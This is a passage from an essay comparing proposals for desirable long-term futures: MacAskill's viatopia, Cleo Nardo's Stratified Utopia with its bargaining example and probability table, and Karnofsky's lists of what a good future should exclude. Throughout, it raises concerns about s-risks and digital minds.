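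A viatopia would also keep a wide range of futures open, help people reflect on their values, and let better arguments win out over time. Its way of making decisions would help people achieve what they value, and it would be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements. MacAskill offers the list only as an illustration.

One reader suggested that markets might be enough if governments prevented monopolies and taxed activities that harm others. Economists have proved that, under certain conditions, competitive markets reach an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Another reader pointed out that this guarantee is weak, because a world with one supremely happy person and 8 billion miserable ones can meet it if any help for the 8 billion would make the happy person worse off. Markets can lead to a much fairer result if a government redistributes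 wealth first, but then the fairness comes mostly from the redistribution. The first reader agreed that redistribution was important and thought existing institutions might be able to handle it.

The same reader asked how aiming for viatopia would differ in practice from solving urgent problems one at a time, since people who do that already want peace, prosperity and safety. MacAskill's essay gives a partial answer, which is that when many huge problems arrive together, solving them one by one doesn't show which should come first. For example, rapid AI development might cure diseases sooner, while slower development would leave more time to improve society's wisdom and ability to coordinate. Someone aiming for viatopia has a reason to accept later cures if moving faster would prevent better futures.

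The list also has a weakness, which the multiplication model makes clear. Abundance and technology increase the effect of whatever a civilisation does, so they make the harm worse if it mistreats digital minds. Reflection and open debate might correct the mistake, but the minds may have no voice in the debate. A viatopia meant to guard against s-risks would probably need to add protection for any being that might suffer, before such beings became numerous. Stability raises a similar problem, because arrangements that are hard to overturn also preserve any mistake built into them.

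### Dividing the universe between different values

Cleo Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* (2025) instead proposes giving incompatible ideals different parts of the universe. Nardo calls some values mundane, such as partying at the weekend, raising children and keeping sacred places. These concern the near future and the region around Earth, and extra galaxies hardly help to satisfy them. Exotic values, such as maximising total welfare, can be satisfied further with more resources and don't depend on location. Nardo has both kinds and thinks each could be 99% satisfied.

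In Nardo's sketch, Earth is at the centre, and people there drive to school and work ordinary jobs in a world without factory farming or extreme poverty. Further out, people live for centuries, redesign their bodies or move into virtual worlds. The outermost regions may contain only vast numbers of tiny blissful minds, or matter arranged in whatever way best satisfies humanity's ideals after long reflection.

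A bargaining example shows why both sides might agree. Suppose the mundane side values all nearby resources at 100 and all distant ones at 1, while the exotic side values them the other way round. Each side gets 50.5 if they split everything equally, but 100 if the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant.

Nardo puts the probability of this outcome at about 5%, by multiplying four rough estimates:

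| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that care about them most | 75% |
| Both kinds of values have similar influence | 50% |
| They still want different resources | 45% |
| The arrangement lasts | 30% |

Its appeal is what Nardo calls the "nothing-to-mourn" principle, that nobody should look at the best future and grieve for something lost. But a reader objected that some ideals can't coexist. One person may see wild nature as full of suffering, while another would find a world managed entirely by AI a kind of torture. Nardo thinks most people who worry about wild animals would care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth, but concedes that this doesn't resolve rival claims to the same holy site. The reader also complained that the essay starts from an attractive future and looks for reasons to expect it, and Nardo accepted the criticism.

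Nardo admits that the same structure could exist in reverse, as a "stratified dystopia" with ordinary misery at the centre and matter designed for pure suffering at the edge. The plan's information barriers are more worrying, because Nardo presents them as mostly an advantage. They would stop people on Earth from learning about the outer regions, so that cosmic projects didn't make their lives seem trivial, but they would also hide any suffering there. If even a small share of the distant galaxies went to someone cruel, or to someone who mistook a miserable mind for a happy one, the people most likely to object would never know about the suffering.

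### Deciding first what must be absent

People find it easier to agree on what a good future should exclude than on what it should contain. In Karnofsky's survey, "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scored at least 4.5 out of 5, well above any complete utopia. His *Visualizing Utopia* therefore starts with today's world without cancer, then removes other things almost everyone considers bad. The result isn't inspiring, but it is clearly better than the present, and it doesn't seem dull, uniform or alien, because everything else stays the same.

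At the other extreme, Karnofsky puts a world of constant pleasure, which many people would call a dystopia. In the worlds between these extremes, people have all they need and spend their time on science, games and far more ambitious art. They still compete, argue and get jealous, though in one version they are calmer about it. A final option puts each of these worlds behind a door in a waiting room. People choose a door and a rule for when they can reconsider, and anyone can design another world and add it. Karnofsky finds this more satisfying than any of the individual worlds. For anyone worried about terrible futures, the rule for reconsidering is the most important part, because it lets people who choose badly leave. But it only works if each person can use it, and Karnofsky's version lets people choose to forget the waiting room for ten years at a time.

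A commenter on *31 Laws of Fun* also thought that listing what to exclude would be more efficient, because people object to far fewer things than they like or don't mind. Another replied that some things should be allowed only under certain conditions or in certain amounts. Pain may be one of them. Yudkowsky would consider keeping some pain, such as that of a blister from a hot stove, while removing pain that is pointless, endless and unendurable.

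Karnofsky's exclusions describe human problems, so the society with a trillion suffering digital workers could satisfy all three popular ones. A list meant to prevent the worst futures would have to cover any being that might feel, and forbid severe suffering that the victim can't end. Such a list would be controversial if it applied to wild animals, because some people value nature with its predators and diseases. The list would also need institutions to enforce it, just as laws against cruelty need inspectors.

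An empty universe would contain nothing that a list of exclusions rules out, so the list also has to require something, at least that some people exist and are glad to be alive. A future that met the whole list would be better than extinction on most moral views. On the fussier views that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, though, it could still be worth only a tiny fraction of the best future.
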